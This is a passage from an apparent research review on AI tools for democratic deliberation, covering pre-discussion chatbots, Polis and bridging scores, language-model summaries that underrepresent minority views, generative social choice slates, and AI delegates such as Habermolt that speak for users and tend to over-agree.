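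Human raters scored 108 messages, and their totals also matched Gemma's fairly well (0.70). The match was poor on some dimensions and almost absent for respect towards groups (0.05). The check shows that the total score measures something people recognise as quality, but it was too small to show whether people would also have rated the chatbot groups' discussions higher. Human raters could answer that question by scoring a few hundred discussions without knowing how each group prepared.

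People who talked to the chatbot were also more likely to look up information elsewhere, because it told them to search when they asked it for facts. Some of the improvement may have come from those searches rather than from reflection.

The effects on people's feelings were smaller and less consistent. Before the discussion, people who had talked to the chatbot reported a better understanding of the other side's reasons than people who had written alone or watched a video. They also reported more empathy with opponents than those who had written alone, but not significantly more than those who had watched a video. Most of these differences faded after the discussion, perhaps because the other participants had by then met real opponents.

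The results on opinion change are more reassuring. During the seven minutes of preparation, 30.1 percent of those who used the chatbot changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17.4 percent of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, people in every condition had changed their ratings by similar amounts and in the same direction. The chatbot seems to have made people reconsider sooner without leading them to a different conclusion. This is better evidence against steering than the charity experiment, but it covers only three policies and one carefully instructed chatbot.

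Some organisers already use this approach. The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) describes DELiberationIO, a separate Stanford platform whose AI questions people about their views before showing them what others think. Washington, D.C. used it in a public session on AI in government in July 2025. The developers say AI moderation improved results in large groups, but the article gives no figures.

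### Choosing a design

Of these designs, only the chatbot used before discussion has direct evidence of improving people's reasoning. Asking questions during the discussion had no obvious effect on it. Parisi and colleagues counted words such as "because", "think" and "why" in the charity discussions, and found an average of 2.80 per person without a facilitator and 2.68 with one that asked questions. Counting words is a crude test, but there is a plausible reason why questions would help more before discussion than during it. A person talking to a chatbot in private has seven minutes to work out an answer and can admit ignorance without embarrassment. In a live group, every question takes up the whole group's time, and the easiest reply is a short one.

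The Stanford platform has an advantage in fairness because its rules directly affect who speaks. Its 45-second limit stops talkative people from going on, which a recap can't do, though a recap may make quiet people feel noticed. The designers can also test whether the private nudges work, because the software skips some at random. Comparing people who got a nudge with people whose nudge was skipped would show whether the nudges led people to speak.

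The risk that a facilitator will change the outcome probably depends on how much it says about the substance. The Stanford platform avoids the anchoring problem by never restating anyone's proposal. It still has some influence, because the organisers choose the arguments on the screen and the nudges draw attention to neglected ones, some of which people may have neglected because they were weak. But anyone can inspect a fixed list of arguments before the discussion starts, whereas a recap can only be inspected once the group has read it.

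These comparisons are loose, because researchers measured consensus in the charity experiment, changes of opinion in Finland, and the quality of messages in the reflection experiment. They could easily close some of the gap by scoring the charity transcripts with the Discourse Quality Index, since the charity and reflection experiments ran on the same software, Deliberate Lab, and Crystal Qian of Google DeepMind worked on both. The most defensible design for a public body choosing today would be a private conversation with a chatbot, followed by a human discussion with a visible queue and no machine recaps while the group is deciding, though nobody has yet tested that combination.

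## Summarising thousands of contributions without losing the minority

A public consultation may bring in thousands of written comments, more than any official has time to read. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a city's transit plan, 200 of which worry about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary could fold those 200 into a heading such as "community impact", or drop them, and still describe the other 98 percent accurately. Officials who read only the summary could approve the plan without knowing about the neighbourhood concerns.

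Organisers can condense this much input by asking participants to vote on each other's statements and reporting the votes, or by having a language model summarise the comments. Voting keeps people's own words but takes more of their time. A language model can handle anything from a one-line complaint to a twenty-page submission, but it replaces participants' words with its own.

### Voting on each other's statements

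Polis is an open-source platform for collecting opinions from large groups. Participants write short statements, such as "Buses should run all night", and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements. They can't reply to each other. In *Position*, a paper arguing for AI-assisted deliberation, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) count this as a strength because replies make it easy for people to attack each other.

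The software turns the votes into a map of opinion:

1. It records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, entering 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass.
2. Principal component analysis, a standard way of simplifying data, finds the two weighted combinations of statements on which people's votes differ most. These give each person a position on a flat map, where people who vote alike appear close together.
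3. K-means clustering sorts the people into *k* groups. It places *k* centres on the map, assigns everyone to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until nobody changes group.
4. The software lists the statements that divide the groups and the ones that all of them tend to support.

*Habermolt* points out that the Habermas Machine produces one statement for a group to share, whereas Polis shows where people disagree. But Polis's two-dimensional map can't show every disagreement. If the main arguments are about fares and parking, and a few dozen people differ from everyone else only on wheelchair access, they will be scattered across the map instead of appearing as a group.

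### Bridging scores

A bridging score ranks statements by their support across groups instead of their total support. A simple version, similar to the one in Polis, multiplies the proportions that agree in each group:

score = (proportion agreeing in group A) × (proportion agreeing in group B)

Suppose that 1,000 people have voted, and the software has found a group of 700 and a group of 300:

| Statement | Agree in group A (700) | Agree in group B (300) | Agree overall | Bridging score |
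|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| Q | 95% | 30% | 75.5% | 0.285 |
| R | 20% | 95% | 42.5% | 0.19 |

Q would win an ordinary vote, with 755 supporters to P's 600. The bridging score ranks P first, because weak support in one group lowers the whole product. Group size doesn't affect the score, so the group of 700 can't win by numbers alone.

This protects the smaller group from Q, but R, the statement its members care about most, still comes last, although 285 of the 300 agree with it. Officials who read only the top of a list ranked by bridging score would therefore learn what a minority can accept but not what it wants. The organisers also need to publish the statements that divide the groups.

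Minorities that are too small to form their own group get no protection. If 30 of the 300 people in group B reject P, P can still reach 60 percent support in that group with the votes of 180 of the other 270.

### Summaries written by a language model

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well language models summarise public opinion. The researchers chose ten questions, on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees, and collected 300 written opinions on each from a different group of Americans. Five language models wrote 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions, then rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it.

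The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that predicts how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its predictions correlated only moderately with people's real ratings, at about 0.48, but the correlation for the best general-purpose language model they tried was about 0.20. They then used the small model to score summaries by 18 language models.

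The average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62, so the choice of model made little difference. All the models represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions and asked people whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. On tariffs, the summaries scored up to 0.08 lower for people who said yes than for everyone else. On how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was about 0.02.

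The researchers also used software to pick out the most unusual opinions on all ten questions. These scored 0.036 lower on average, while opinions picked at random scored 0.001 lower. One point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 here, so the average gap is about 0.3 of a point and the largest is about 0.6.

These gaps are consistent but modest, and even a fair summary would have a gap, because a summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support will match a rare opinion less closely than a common one. Some of the unusual opinions may also have been confused or off topic. A comparison with human summarisers would show how much of the gap is avoidable, but the study compared only language models.

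Scores improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models fail to make use of larger sets. Alternatively, the first hundred people may have already made most of the arguments.

### Comments in the middle of the pile

In the same study, the researchers tested two models on sets of 500 and 1,000 comments. The appendix reports that a comment's position made no consistent difference to how well the summary represented it, though the introduction mentions "order bias". Enríquez and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that summaries depend on the order of the comments.

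There is better evidence for an order effect in parliamentary debates. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five language models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. They then had another model use each summary to reconstruct what a particular speaker had said. If it couldn't, the summary had lost that speaker's contribution. Three human experts checked a sample of the reconstructions and found 96 percent accurate and complete.

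Most of the models represented speakers in the middle of a debate worst. Summaries by the two smallest, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, left many of these speakers out entirely. The table shows how closely the reconstructions matched the original speeches, with 1 as a perfect match, as calculated from the regression results that Cunningham and colleagues published:

| Model and method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
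|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, in one step | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in stages | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, in one step | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, in stages | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

In the staged method, the model first summarises each speech separately under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals. It then combines what all the speakers said under each heading and writes the final summary from that. This method represented speakers more equally, partly by representing the first speakers less well. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not reduce the bias, and it made GPT-5's summaries less accurate overall.

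Staging did not remove two other gaps. Speakers of languages other than English fared worse, even when the models worked from the parliament's official English translations, perhaps because the translations had lost some of the meaning. Members of left-of-centre parties fared better than others, mainly because the summaries left out less of what they said.

Comments in a consultation, unlike speeches in a debate, usually have no natural order, so organisers could summarise them several times, reshuffling them before each run, and compare the results. Each summary might still underrepresent the comments in the middle, but those would be different comments each time.

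Another remedy is to have the model estimate how common each opinion is before it writes the summary. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), this can help larger models cover minority views better, but it works less reliably in smaller models, which have trouble with the counting.

### Whether models find the same themes

Anyone in the United States can comment on a proposed federal regulation, and the agency must answer the significant points. How the agency sorts the comments therefore affects which arguments it has to answer. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested four language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,260 comments about a rule that would have required shops that accept food-assistance benefits to stock a wider range of foods.

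The models were good at telling whether a comment supported the rule, matching human judgment 93 to 96 percent of the time on a sample of 150 comments. They were much less consistent in identifying a comment's main argument. When each model could name the argument in its own words, all four gave a comment the same theme only 1.4 percent of the time, even after software had grouped labels with similar meanings.

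That figure probably exaggerates the problem. One convenience-store worker wrote that the rule would force the shop to display food that would spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled the comment "small store burden", Gemini "inventory waste", and the other two "small business impact". All three labels are reasonable, and grouping labels more strictly or loosely would have changed the result.

In a second test, Najera and colleagues gave the models 17 categories that nutrition experts had developed for the same comments. All four models still agreed on the category for only 29.9 percent of comments. Their accuracy against the human sample ranged from 41 percent for Mistral Medium to 70 percent for Gemini. Some of the disagreement therefore came from weaker models making mistakes, but even the best model disagreed with the human reader on three comments in ten. An agency that checked only whether its software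 could tell support from opposition would have missed these disagreements.

Models also differ from people in the kinds of points they make. *DOCKET* (2026) had language models write comments on proposed US regulations as though they were members of the public. Sixty percent of the models' claims were about procedure, compared with 16 percent of people's, and only 0.8 percent of the models' claims were based on personal experience. Summarising comments is a different task from writing them, but if summaries show the same pattern, the shopkeeper's account of spoiled food would be among the first things left out. Researchers could test for that directly.

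### Discovering and generating consensus

Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that discovers consensus among positions people have written from AI that generates consensus statements. They think the first supports human deliberation, while the second risks replacing it. On this view, Polis discovers consensus and the Habermas Machine generates it.

The distinction works well for Polis. Its designers choose the number of groups and the scoring formula, which affects which statements rank highest, but every statement on the list has a human author and a count of human votes.

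It works less well once a language model picks and words the themes. Nobody in the food-assistance consultation voted for "inventory waste". The four models often found different themes, though they should have found roughly the same ones if the themes were already in the comments. Enríquez and colleagues nevertheless count summarising thousands of contributions as a use in which AI draws no conclusions on people's behalf. One of their examples of discovery is a project that used bridging scores to find responses with support across demographic groups. They say the project also used language models to turn those responses into policy guidelines, which means writing new text.

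A more useful test is whether participants have voted on the exact words that officials will read. The Habermas Machine generates statements, and the members of the group rank them. But when a model summarises 10,000 comments, its summary may reach a minister before any of the contributors have seen it. Organisers could fix this by putting the model's themes back on Polis as statements for people to vote on, though this would add another round.

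### A guaranteed place on the list

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more formal protection for minorities. A language model writes a short list of statements, called a slate, meant to represent opinions in proportion to their support. With 100 people and five statements, any 20 people who think alike should have a statement that represents their view.

More precisely, let *n* be the number of people and *k* the number of statements on the slate. Person *i* would give statement α a rating of *u*ᵢ(α). Every person is matched to one statement on the slate, written ω(*i*), with *n*/*k* people to each statement, rounded up or down. The slate satisfies "balanced justified representation" if there is a way to do this matching so that no group of people *S*, statement α and rating θ meet all three of these conditions:

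- |*S*| ≥ *n*/*k*
- *u*ᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in *S*
- *u*ᵢ(ω(*i*)) < θ for everyone in *S*

In words, if a group is large enough to deserve a statement and all its members would rate some statement α at least θ, then at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate at least θ. The statement α can be anything anyone might write, even if nobody proposed it, so the guarantee is much stronger than one that covers only the options on a ballot.

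Suppose a city asks 100 residents about driverless taxis. Forty-two would allow them everywhere, 36 want a trial in one district, and 22 want the city to compensate taxi drivers before allowing any. Each resident would rate a good statement of their own view 5 on a scale from 0 to 6, and statements of the other two views 2 or lower. If the city published the five most popular statements, all five could be versions of "allow them everywhere", because each version would have 42 supporters.

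Fish and colleagues' procedure adds one statement at a time. In each round, the model looks for the statement that 20 of the remaining people would rate most highly, judged by the least satisfied of the 20. The procedure adds that statement to the slate, sets aside the 20 people who like it best, and starts again with the rest:

| Round | Statement added | Supporters of each view still unmatched (everywhere / trial / compensate) |
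|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow them everywhere | 22 / 36 / 22 |
| 2 | Hold a trial in one district | 22 / 16 / 22 |
| 3 | Compensate drivers first | 22 / 16 / 2 |
| 4 | Allow them everywhere, in other words | 2 / 16 / 2 |
| 5 | A compromise, such as a trial with a compensation fund | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The people who want compensation get a statement of their own, which would have ranked near the bottom under a bridging score. The last 20 people get a compromise that they might rate only 3. This doesn't break the guarantee, because they hold three different views and no single statement would please them all.

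The formal guarantee is weaker than this example suggests. It allows up to 19 of the 22 people who want compensation to be matched to a statement they rate below 5, because the definition is violated only when 20 of them are matched that badly. It therefore guarantees a good match for only three of the 22, although the group's view would still appear on the slate.

Smaller groups need a longer slate to be sure of a place. Twelve people out of 100 need at least nine statements, and the 200 residents in Weinberg's example would need 50, which is a lot to read but far less than 10,000 comments.

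*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* instead gave minorities the power to block a single group statement. That suits a group that has to adopt one text, while a slate suits officials who want to know what people think before they decide. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), generative social choice was then the only method with a verifiable guarantee of representation.

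### What the guarantee requires of the model

The proof assumes that the language model can perfectly predict how any participant would rate any statement and can write the best possible statement for any group.

Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o's predictions using detailed answers about abortion policy from 100 Americans. Its predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two actual ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7 percent of the time. It was worse at writing statements for groups because it had trouble identifying which people could agree on one. The researchers therefore used a clustering method to find like-minded people and left only the writing to the model.

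The researchers then produced a slate of five statements, showed it to 100 new people and matched them to the statements in equal groups. Of the 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two points on the scale. Only one gave a rating below "well", the midpoint.

This result supports the guarantee regardless of the model's accuracy. Only 16 people rated their statement below "excellently", and a group needs 20 people to have a valid complaint, so no group in the new sample could complain that all its members had missed out on an "excellent" statement. Some group might still have had a claim to an "exceptional" one. But the test covered one topic and 100 people, so it provides little evidence about a consultation with thousands of participants and a 2 percent minority.

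A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), proves what remains of the guarantee when the model makes mistakes. It also lets statements differ in length, so that a group deserves a share of the total space instead of a number of statements. If predicted ratings are never wrong by more than β, and the model's statements never fall short of the best possible by more than δ, a group can complain only if its members would gain more than

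2β + δ

With β and δ both at half a point, the slate could leave a group up to 1.5 points worse off than it should be. A further allowance, for a model that misses some groups or uses the available space poorly, raises the size a group must reach for the guarantee to apply. β limits the worst error, and GPT-4o's average error was 0.93, so its worst errors must have been larger. Even with β at 0.93, the slack would be almost two points on a scale from 0 to 6. Newer models probably predict better, which would strengthen the guarantee without any change to the procedure.

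Scale is also a problem, because the model needs everyone's opinions as input when it writes a statement, and thousands of long submissions may not fit into a single request. Fish and colleagues prove that if opinions can follow any pattern, no practical procedure can keep the guarantee while showing the model only a small part of the group at a time. If opinions have some structure, such as a few underlying dimensions, a random sample is enough, and its size doesn't depend on the size of the population. For five statements and three dimensions, their formula gives a sample of roughly 12,000 people times an unspecified constant. Sampling could therefore help with a national consultation, but not with one of a few hundred people.

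### Letting people contest the summary

Weinberg recommends showing participants how the system categorised their input and letting them report mistakes. A resident who had written about the immigrant neighbourhood might see their comment next to its category and the summary sentence meant to cover it, and could then say whether that sentence was fair. *Habermolt* already lets people edit or withdraw an opinion that an AI agent submitted for them, and it recalculates the group's result after any edit. It also sends users a weekly email about the contribution most likely to have misrepresented them, so they don't have to search for mistakes.

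The clause-by-clause links in Zaghouani's blueprint would also let people look up which parts of a summary their comment had influenced. The system would score each summary automatically. A coverage score would compare the summary with each cluster of comments and flag any cluster whose closest match fell below 0.7, where 1 means the same meaning. An erasure score would rise if the summary left out criticisms that people had marked as important.

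Scores of this kind can miss the worst errors, because sentences with opposite meanings often use similar words. Cunningham and colleagues show this with an invented debate about spending money on doughnuts. On a common measure of similarity, a faithful summary scored 0.79. A summary that swapped the views of a supporter and an opponent scored 0.72, higher than an accurate paraphrase, which scored 0.62. So a summary could pass a coverage test and still lead officials to believe, wrongly, that the neighbourhood supported the plan.

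Najera and colleagues suggest running several models and sending the comments they disagree about to human readers. In 266 of their 1,260 cases, the four models split three or four ways on the category or disagreed about whether the comment supported the rule, even when they used the experts' categories. Staff would have to read about a fifth of the comments, which is manageable. But this method would miss any comment that all the models misread in the same way.

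Human readers can also contribute ideas that the models miss. In a smaller test with 40 comments, a human annotator revised 21 of their own labels after seeing the models' labels. Nine of the revised labels expressed an idea that none of the models had originally produced.

Leaving aside text planted to manipulate the model, the main weakness of letting people contest a summary is that they have to come back and read it. Those who do will probably be the people with the most time and confidence. Organisers could instead contact a random sample of contributors, but a sample of 300 from Weinberg's 10,000 would include only about six of the 200 people worried about the neighbourhood. They would do better to weight the sample towards people whose comments fit their assigned category badly, since a summary is most likely to lose those comments.

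## AI delegates that deliberate in people's place

AI mediators save work for whoever runs a deliberation, but participants still have to read the question, write an opinion and come back when the text changes. *Habermolt* gives this remaining work as the main reason for building AI delegates. Someone whose delegate did the reading and writing could take part in dozens of deliberations they would never have time to attend themselves.

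### Early digital representatives

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) decided that a good delegate doesn't have to write what the person would have written, as long as the group ends up with an outcome worth as much to its members.

One test of AI delegates used data from 2,290 participants in the Habermas Machine experiments. Language models replaced people only for criticising the draft statement. One participant supported a wealth tax but worried that rich people would leave the country if it was too severe. A small model trained on other participants' critiques left out this worry and wrote that the draft captured the issue well. A model 30 times larger included the worry.

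When trained models wrote one member's critique, or everyone's, the revised statements scored about as well as the originals. But the scores came from a model that predicts agreement, not from participants. The mediator also tended to ignore unusual critiques, so a delegate could misreport a lone dissenter's objection without changing the outcome and still be a good representative by this definition. Jarrett and colleagues meant their delegates for simulations, not as substitutes for human accountability.

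### How Habermolt works

Habermolt, a public website that Joseph Low, Oscar Duys and colleagues described in May 2026, uses delegates in deliberations between real users. It works like this:

1. **Interview.** The delegate chats with its user and saves what it learns about their values in a written memory, which the user can read and edit.
2. **Joining.** On a schedule the user sets, the delegate looks through the open deliberations and joins those its memory seems to cover. The user may not know that it has done so. Users can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them about the topic.
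3. **Stating an opinion.** The delegate writes two to four sentences on the user's behalf. Its instructions forbid hedging or presenting both sides, and tell it to admit when the memory gives no clear position.
4. **Drafting.** It reads all the other opinions and can propose a group statement if an important position seems to be missing.
5. **Ranking.** Every delegate ranks the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner. When a new statement arrives, the software puts it in the middle of each existing ranking until the delegates next review them.
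6. **Correction.** Users can change anything their delegate has written, and the software then recalculates the result.

The delegates exchange opinions, draft statements and rankings but never talk to each other, so none of them has to answer an objection. Deliberations have no fixed end, and the "consensus" is whichever statement is currently winning. Low and Duys acknowledge in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that the ranking method guarantees a consensus and may favour bland statements that nobody objects to. A winning statement therefore doesn't show that the users agree, or even that their delegates do.

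### What its builders found

By the time of the paper, Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 delegates and 2,404 opinions. Many of the opinions were alike. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, opinions that delegates wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. However, only 33 opinions came from such interviews, and people willing to sit through one may have more distinctive views. One deliberation gives stronger evidence of similarity, as 36 of its 54 opinions began "Technical safety governance is".

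A mathematical model by Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, suggests why this might happen. A delegate fills the gaps in what it knows about a person with the language model's default view:

delegate's expected position = λ × person's position + (1 − λ) × default position

The weight λ on the person's own view rises from 0 towards 1 as the person reveals more, but explaining everything would take unlimited effort, so people stop early. Suppose two neighbours are deciding what percentage of a street budget to spend on trees. Asha wants 90, Ben wants 40, and the model's default is 60. If they met and split the difference, they would settle on 65. But if Asha tells her delegate a lot (λ = 0.8) and Ben tells his very little (λ = 0.2), the delegates argue for 84 and 56, and the average is 70, so Asha gains at Ben's expense even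 though neither has lied.

Chen and colleagues measure each person's loss as the square of their distance from the result. The neighbours' combined loss rises from 1,250 to 1,300, and delegates never reduce combined loss in the model. Delegates can still be worthwhile if participating in person takes up enough of people's time.

Habermolt's data only partly fit this model. If delegates fall back on defaults because they lack information, those with longer memories should write more distinctive opinions. Instead, their opinions were slightly more similar to other people's. Perhaps the users who reveal the most are also alike, or perhaps the delegates make poor use of what users tell them. Either way, asking users to fill in a longer profile may not help.

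The builders also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two language models as judges. Habermolt's method represented the delegates' views best, but the judges gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A single model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. *Habermolt* concludes that statements can't be both highly representative and highly specific. But the judges disagreed about how well the specific statements represented the delegates' views. One preferred them to an ordinary summary in only 26 percent of clear-cut comparisons. The other preferred them in 87 percent, close to its 93 percent for Habermolt's method. Asking the users would have been a better test.

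The most worrying result is that only eight of the 91 users whose delegates had submitted an opinion through the site ever revised one. Those who complained mostly said that their delegate had overstated their view, left out a consideration or used jargon. One wrote, "I don't even know what this is saying". The other 83 may have been satisfied, but Low and Duys suspect that people don't check when nothing depends on the result. Correcting a delegate's memory also changes only its future opinions, so the more active a delegate has been, the more old mistakes its user has to find.

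### How people feel about being represented

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans each tried three processes for dividing a budget among four priorities in AI policy. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an AI delegate interviewed them and then spoke for them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when people spoke for themselves, 6.9 with the delegate and 6.1 with the single system.

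Anthis and colleagues report that delegates closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single system and speaking in person, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure matches the results of one questionnaire. The published effect sizes imply that delegates closed less of the satisfaction gap on two other measures, about 58 percent when people compared the three processes directly and 40 percent in the ratings they gave during the process.

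The participants who spoke for themselves were also talking to AI, not to other people. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants whether they would prefer a delegate or a discussion with other humans, opinions split evenly. This is encouraging for delegates, but the question was hypothetical. Some participants also felt they had lost control, and one said their delegate had been "steamrolled".

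People's influence depended partly on how they instructed their delegates. In 6,000 simulated discussions, being represented brought the final budget 6.2 percentage points closer to a person's preference, on average. Telling the delegate to write 100 words per message instead of 5 added about 3.4 points, and telling it to be as uncooperative as possible, instead of as cooperative as possible, added about 3.1. Delegates could therefore allow more people to participate but make their influence less equal, because people who know how to instruct a delegate would have more.

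### Replaying 100 human groups

Delegates may also agree more readily than the people they represent. Anthis and colleagues first had delegates for simulated people write rules for large groups of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended as early as the procedure allowed, because the delegates already agreed. The researchers had to change the task to dividing a budget to get lasting disagreement.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested this against real conversations in which people tried to solve the card-selection task, a well-known logic puzzle. Suppose four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the task is to decide which cards to turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is A and 7, because only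 a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, but nothing on the back of that card could break it.

Each person had answered alone, discussed the puzzle with their group by text, and answered again. Shao set aside 100 of these groups and created an agent for each participant that started from that person's first answer. The agents knew the cards and the rule, but not the solution or each other's starting answers. In the main version, Shao instructed them to defend their answers but allowed them to change those answers or pass instead of speaking. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model in ordinary chat mode and in reasoning mode.

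How often the human groups agreed depends on how one counts silent members. About a fifth of participants never posted a message, and the records treat each person's last known choice as final. A group therefore counted as divided if three members settled on A and 7 while a fourth said nothing and stayed recorded as choosing A and 4. By this method, 24 percent of groups reached full agreement, but leaving out people who never posted raises the figure to 57 percent. The agents almost always spoke and had to give a final answer, so comparing them with the 24 percent would be unfair to the humans.

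A fairer comparison uses the 45 groups in which everyone spoke. Among the human groups, 51.1 percent reached full agreement, compared with 85.2 percent of the chat agents' groups and 95.6 percent of the reasoning agents' groups. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, and these groups were smaller than average. But using the answers people submitted, which was possible for 98 groups, gave almost the same gaps, of 34 and 44 percentage points.

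Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle, so that the models couldn't rely on remembering the famous solution. The table shows the results as percentages of all 100 groups. The human figures use the stricter count, which includes silent members.

| Groups | All agreed on the right answer | All agreed on a wrong answer | Did not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
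| People, original puzzle | 11.0 | 13.0 | 76.0 |
| Chat agents, original | 54.0 | 32.0 | 14.0 |
| Reasoning agents, original | 84.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Chat agents, reworded | 36.7 | 43.3 | 20.0 |
| Reasoning agents, reworded | 24.7 | 74.0 | 1.3 |

On the reworded puzzle, the reasoning agents unanimously agreed on a wrong answer in 74 percent of groups, so their unanimity was not a reliable sign that they were right.

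In another test, Shao hid the agents' messages from each other on the original puzzle. The reasoning agents still all agreed in 91 percent of groups, presumably because copies of one model solve a puzzle in the same way. The chat agents' rate fell from 87 to 31 percent, so they depended much more on reading each other's messages. Reading them also made the chat agents more likely to agree on a wrong answer, which happened in 32 percent of groups with messages visible and 5 percent with messages hidden.

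### Does this apply to political questions?

Shao's main results come from one model. A second model, Qwen3-14B, reached full agreement in 65.7 percent of groups, far above the strictest human figure but only about 14 points above the human figure of 52 percent based on submitted answers. The puzzle also has a right answer, unlike most political disagreements.

On a subjective question, Shao found the opposite pattern. In a Japanese classroom, twenty people in five groups discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. Those who had looked for jobs initially held different views from those who hadn't, but most of that gap had closed by the end. In two of the three versions of the simulation, the agents closed the gap by only about a third as much as the people had. In the third, which kept reminding agents of their starting opinions, they closed it by about two thirds as much. The study had few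 participants and ran each version only once, so this is only weak evidence that agents sometimes agree too little, and Shao presents it that way.

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses much more data, from 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. They discussed 107 contested claims, for example that euthanasia can be justified, and gave their private opinions before and after. Agents based on these people converged much more than the people did. Training small models on the human conversations reduced the problem, although the agents still didn't change their opinions quite as people do. Too much agreement therefore seems to be the more common error, including on questions without a right answer.

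Agents can also give too little weight to what others say. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) recreated South Korea's poll on the Shin Gori reactors, with agents based on real respondents' answers to the first survey. The agents failed to match even the results of that survey, and they discounted arguments attributed to other participants. A group of agents can therefore end up agreeing even though none of them was persuaded.

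### Systems that report disagreement

If agents agree too easily, designers can stop treating agreement as the goal. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) found that running each point of view on a different language model significantly reduced "artificial consensus". This fits Shao's finding that copies of one model often agree without communicating.

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for policymakers that reports continuing disagreement as a finding. The user or a language model chooses stakeholders with conflicting values. Agents playing these stakeholders make proposals and object to each other's, and each objection must quote the argument it attacks. A proposal counts as agreed only if it survives the objections. The system then assesses each position against several standards, such as ethical traditions or the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

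For a minister, a list of who objects and why may be more useful than a paragraph everyone can sign. But KITA AI treats an unanswered objection as conceded, so an agent can lose a point by failing to reply. Its stakeholders are types of people, not individuals, so nobody can complain of being misrepresented. A group left out at the start also stays out. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say the results aren't a public consultation and experts have to interpret them.

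Other designs also leave the final judgement to people. In *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), agents that can't find a compromise pass their remaining disagreement to a human user, who decides. *EJAI* (2026), a system for disputes about data centres, gives two AI personas the same evidence and sets out their exchange in a table for the public to judge.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that simulated deliberation is fundamentally different from real deliberation, because language models neither start with people's varied perspectives nor develop them. Chuang and colleagues' results suggest that training can partly close the gap between how models and people behave. But even if a delegate imitated someone perfectly, it would still be unclear whether that person is bound by what the delegate agrees to.

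### What delegates can and can't replace

Delegates are most useful for work that doesn't need anyone's consent, such as exploring options, drafting proposals and flagging conflicts. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, had agents write 40 constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. The 627 clauses covered 50 topics, and some had no direct equivalent in human law, such as a guaranteed minimum of computing power. The emphasis varied by model family. Half of one family's clauses concerned freedom of thought and expression, compared with only 12 percent of another's. Officials who want a wide range of options should therefore use several models, and people still have to pick out the good ideas.

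Consent is harder, because predicting what someone would say doesn't give a delegate permission to say it. Team Mirai, a Japanese political party, uses AI to draft policy submissions from conversations with citizens. According to Existential Hope's *Supercooperation*, the party accepts a summary only after the citizen confirms it is accurate. Habermolt could do the same, since reading a few sentences takes less than a minute. But its delegates could then no longer act while their users were away, and someone with a delegate in a hundred deliberations would have to check a hundred opinions.

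Delegates also can't learn on a person's behalf. At the start of Mongolia's deliberative poll, a majority of participants supported a second chamber of parliament, but that majority disappeared once they had thought about the question. Delegates that faithfully represented the participants' starting opinions would have reported the original majority. If the delegates had instead changed their positions during the discussion, they would have committed people to a conclusion those people hadn't reached. More accurate delegates wouldn't solve this problem, because deliberation is meant to give people the chance to change their minds.

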